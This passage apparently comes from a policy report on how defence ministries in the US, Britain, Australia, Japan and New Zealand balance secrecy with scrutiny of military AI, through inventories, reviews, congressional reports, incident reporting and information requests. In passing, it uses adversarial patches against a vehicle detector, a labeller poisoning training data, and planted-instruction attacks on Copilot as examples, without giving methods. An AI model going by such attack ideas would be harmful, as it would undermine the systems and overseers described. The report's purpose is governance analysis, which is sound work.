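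US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI in an inventory, but the Advancing American AI Act exempts the Pentagon. In late 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) acknowledged the exemption in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* and said the department remained "committed to transparency". M-24-10 was a White House memorandum on managing the risks of government AI. The CDAO said it would identify uses of AI that might affect people's rights or safety, apply the memorandum's risk practices to them, and keep an internal inventory. It reported granting no waivers from the risk practices.

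Outsiders can check the ethical principles, responsible-AI toolkit and free testing software that the statement lists, because the department had published them. But they cannot tell whether the internal inventory is complete or whether a project on it followed the risk practices. The memorandum also excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, so it probably never covered the vehicle detector. The White House replaced the memorandum in April 2025, so the statement is better evidence of what the department promised in 2024 than of what it does now.

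British law exempts particular information instead of the whole ministry. Under section 26 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials may withhold information if releasing it would be likely to harm the country's defence or the effectiveness of its armed forces. They must still weigh the public interest in releasing it, and the requester can complain to an independent commissioner. The ministry could therefore withhold the patterns that fool a detector, but would find it harder to justify withholding the date of its last AI policy review.

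Australia exempts its whole defence portfolio from the government-wide policy on responsible use of AI, which requires agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. The portfolio may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. The defence department can still publish such information, and it released its own AI policy in 2026. But it can choose what to disclose, and it is unlikely to publish a list of systems that failed their tests.

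### Publishing research on attacks

Most of what the public knows about adversarial patches comes from published research, which an enemy can read as easily as a defender can. US policy has nevertheless favoured openness since 1985. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued that year, the results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over such research, the government is supposed to classify it rather than impose informal limits.

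The directive distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development and design. A university that tests patches on a free, public detector is doing fundamental research, while a company that tests them on the Army's own detector is not. The Pentagon's standard contract clause on disclosure makes a similar distinction. It forbids contractors to release unclassified information about their work without approval, except on projects that a contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

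A rule based on the kind of project can miss the actual danger. Suppose a defence company secretly built the vehicle detector on a free model, and a university team publishes a patch that fools the free model. The paper might help an enemy hide trucks, even though nobody on the team knows the military version exists. American officials could not simply classify the paper, because they can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If they asked the team to keep quiet, they would reveal which model the detector came from. The best response would be to read the paper and retrain the detector.

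Japan's defence ministry has funded research at universities, institutes and companies since 2015 through its procurement agency. The agency's published terms state that it will not restrict publication, give researchers secret information or designate their results as secret. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, still objected that the programme involved too much government intervention in research. Outsiders can check the science because the results can appear in ordinary journals, but the terms do not let them examine a later prototype built on it.

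Ministries are stricter about flaws in their live systems. Under the Pentagon's vulnerability disclosure policy, outsiders may test its publicly accessible systems and report what they find, but may not publish the details without written permission. In commercial software, many researchers give the maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not a fix is ready. Researchers who follow the Pentagon's policy can't use such a deadline to speed up a repair. The policy also doesn't let outsiders test the vehicle detector, which runs on a closed network.

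### Ways of combining secrecy with scrutiny

A ministry that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to selected people. The arrangements below differ in who sees the evidence and how much everyone else can confirm afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Internal or cleared reviewers | Ministry staff, sometimes with outside experts | That a review process exists and who may take part |
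| Public rules with unpublished procedures | The project and its reviewers | The questions, but not the answers or the pass mark |
| Classified annex to a legislature | Committee members and cleared staff | The unclassified part, if the committee releases it |
| Confidential incident reporting | A designated official | Totals and trends, if anyone publishes them |
| Sharing among allies | Allied officials | Usually only that the countries cooperate |
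| Information request | Anyone, after officials have removed sensitive parts | What one document contained on one date |

### Who reviews in Japan

Japan combines internal reviewers with public rules. Its Ministry of Defense has published the questions that a high-risk project must answer, but the ministry's guideline leaves the detailed procedures and institutional arrangements to be "stipulated separately". Legal experts and the responsible offices take part in the legal and policy review. A meeting of internal staff with specialist knowledge of AI conducts the technical review, which covers security, and asks outside experts for opinions "as necessary".

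The Japan Times identifies objectivity and reliability as a key challenge because ministry officials do the screening. The reviewers and the project office work for the same minister, who may have promised the system to parliament. The reviewers or their superiors also decide when outside help is needed. A team that has never seen a successful patch attack might not realise it needs advice from someone who has carried one out.

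Starting with internal staff makes sense because they can see secret test results without a long vetting process, know how the armed forces would use the system, and can order changes that an outside academic could only suggest. An outsider who depends on the ministry for research money might not be more independent. The weakness is that nobody outside can tell a demanding internal review from a lenient one.

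The ministry could narrow that gap without publishing anything about a particular system. It could report each year how many projects it reviewed, how many it sent back, how many it cancelled and how often it consulted an outside expert. An enemy could not learn from these figures which projects were weak. But if the ministry had reviewed 20 projects, sent none back and consulted no outside experts, a member of parliament would have good reason to ask why.

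The reviews also depend on what companies disclose, and The Japan Times reports that the AI data relate to intellectual property. If companies withhold training data, the ministry's reviewers cannot check it for frames that a hostile labeller has mislabelled. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit who reads the data, but not to keep it from the reviewers. Japan's Ministry of Defense says that the guideline is partly meant to give businesses predictability. A standard contract clause on what companies must disclose, and how the ministry will protect it, would serve both that aim and security.

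### Reports to the US Congress

Congress often asks for an unclassified report and allows the Pentagon to add a classified annex. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how Congress has used this method for autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The unclassified notification must give the reason, describe the system and estimate how long the waiver will last.

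A committee with both parts can compare the unclassified reason for a waiver with the classified details, which an outsider cannot do. Even the unclassified part goes to the committees, not to the public, so a researcher may have to wait for a member to release it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Section 1061 doesn't require the department to notify the committees again if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first estimated. A waiver described as lasting six months could continue for years without another notification.

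The wording of a duty also determines what the committees see. Section 1533 requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A vehicle detector with 300 operators would not count, nor would a powerful model used only by a small planning staff. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such systems may carry the highest stakes and be the hardest to monitor, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

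The public can't always tell whether a required oversight step has been taken. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material indicating whether it existed, and the act does not require the department to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee, a way of pressing for an answer that outside researchers don't have.

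### A confidential programme for AI incidents

Annual reports depend on somebody in the department knowing about a problem. An engineer who discovers the striped tarpaulin may keep quiet for fear of delaying the project, and a contractor for fear of losing the contract. Confidential reporting is meant to make speaking up safer for them.

NASA has used the method in aviation since 1976. It collects reports of near misses from pilots and controllers, removes their names and makes many of the reports public. Publishing a report about ice on a wing doesn't make the ice more dangerous. A military programme can protect the people who report in the same way, but it must be more careful about publication, because an enemy who read a report about the tarpaulin would learn what to buy.

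The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026, would make the Secretary of Defense require prompt reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities to one designated official. Incidents would include unintended harm, a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses that could have caused significant harm. A vulnerability would be an exploitable weakness that could, among other things, materially affect a mission. Staff would therefore have to report a serious weakness to roof patches even if no enemy had exploited it.

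The official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local team. For a department-wide problem, the secretary would have to require a written correction plan and check that any mitigation in it was in place before the system continued operating. The text refers to mitigation measures "if any", so a detector with a weakness that nobody could fix might stay in service. The programme would also need a way to get logs and model information quickly, or the official might be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

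Under the House Armed Services Committee text, service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. This would cover an employee of the labelling firm who noticed that a colleague was deleting trucks. But the text forbids retaliation by the department, not by the employee's own company, so the employee would have to rely on other laws to keep the job. The protected process also does not cover independent researchers.

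From 2027 to 2031 the secretary would send the defence committees a yearly report with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the action taken. The report would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex. If a committee released it, outsiders could see whether the programme was receiving reports, but a rise from 40 reports to 400, for example, could mean either that systems had become worse or that staff had started to trust the programme.

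Another part of the same text would give Congress a less useful measure. The department would aim to put new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, with adversarial testing and a register of each system's security status. But the yearly report to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day target, so members would have to ask separately how the systems performed under attack.

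According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its bill, which includes an incident-reporting programme, on 22 July 2026. The main obstacle was the war in Iran, not anything related to AI. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most House Democrats voted against the bill because of the war, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's version for the same reason.

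The proposal still had a reasonable chance, since Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on AI incident reporting in both the House and Senate drafts. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, lawmakers in early December expected to release it within days. It was not yet public whether the joint text still included the programme.

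### Sharing among allies

An ally can check a claim in ways the public cannot. If Britain and the United States use the same vehicle detector, a British red team can try its own adversarial patches and compare the results with the American report. It may also have footage from regions the Americans never filmed. Any disagreement between the teams would be worth investigating, but matching results would be weaker evidence if both had used the same library of attacks.

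Sharing can make scrutiny at home harder, however. Allies normally exchange secret information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without the owner's consent. A British parliamentary committee that asked about an American test might therefore have to wait for the US government's permission, even if British forces relied on the detector every day. Each extra recipient also adds a place from which spies could steal the information. Allies can reduce that risk by describing a weakness without sharing the exact pattern that exploits it, though the recipient then has to do more work to confirm the weakness.

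### The New Zealand release

An information request can lead to the release of documents that a ministry never planned to publish. New Zealand's defence force released a six-page risk assessment of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, after a request under the country's Official Information Act. According to RNZ, the national radio broadcaster, the assessment dated from May 2025 and covered the free version of the tool. It gave Copilot a "low to moderate risk profile" but called for stricter governance and mitigation as soon as possible to stop the risk from growing. The vulnerabilities it listed included reliance on public data from outside the force, misuse by staff, and unclear rules on how far to anonymise information.

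The defence force put Copilot on phones, tablets and laptops that September. When RNZ asked in 2026 whether it had put the recommended measures in place and validated them, the force replied that it was drafting a directive on acceptable use and had no date for issuing it. The public needed both the released assessment and RNZ's follow-up question to compare the advice with what the force had done a year later, because the assessment contained only recommendations and a reporter who had not read it would not have known what to ask.

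The force said that it had carried out a full risk assessment and put controls in place, and an unfinished directive doesn't show that those controls failed. According to an internal question-and-answer sheet in the same release, the rollout could be fast because Copilot inherited the controls of the force's existing Microsoft software. The sheet also said that staff could enter material marked up to "restricted" but could not use the tool on secret systems. An outsider could learn the rules from these papers, but not whether staff obeyed them or whether anyone had tried to attack the assistant with a planted instruction.

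This was also an easy case for openness. Millions of people use Copilot, a commercial product, so the assessment revealed little that an enemy could not guess. If somebody asked for the attack tests on a vehicle detector, officials would probably refuse. New Zealand's act lets them withhold information without weighing the public interest if its release would be likely to prejudice the country's security or defence. The requester could complain to the Ombudsman, an independent officer who can examine the papers and decide whether the refusal was justified. A finding that the secrecy was lawful would still give the public no evidence that the detector was secure.
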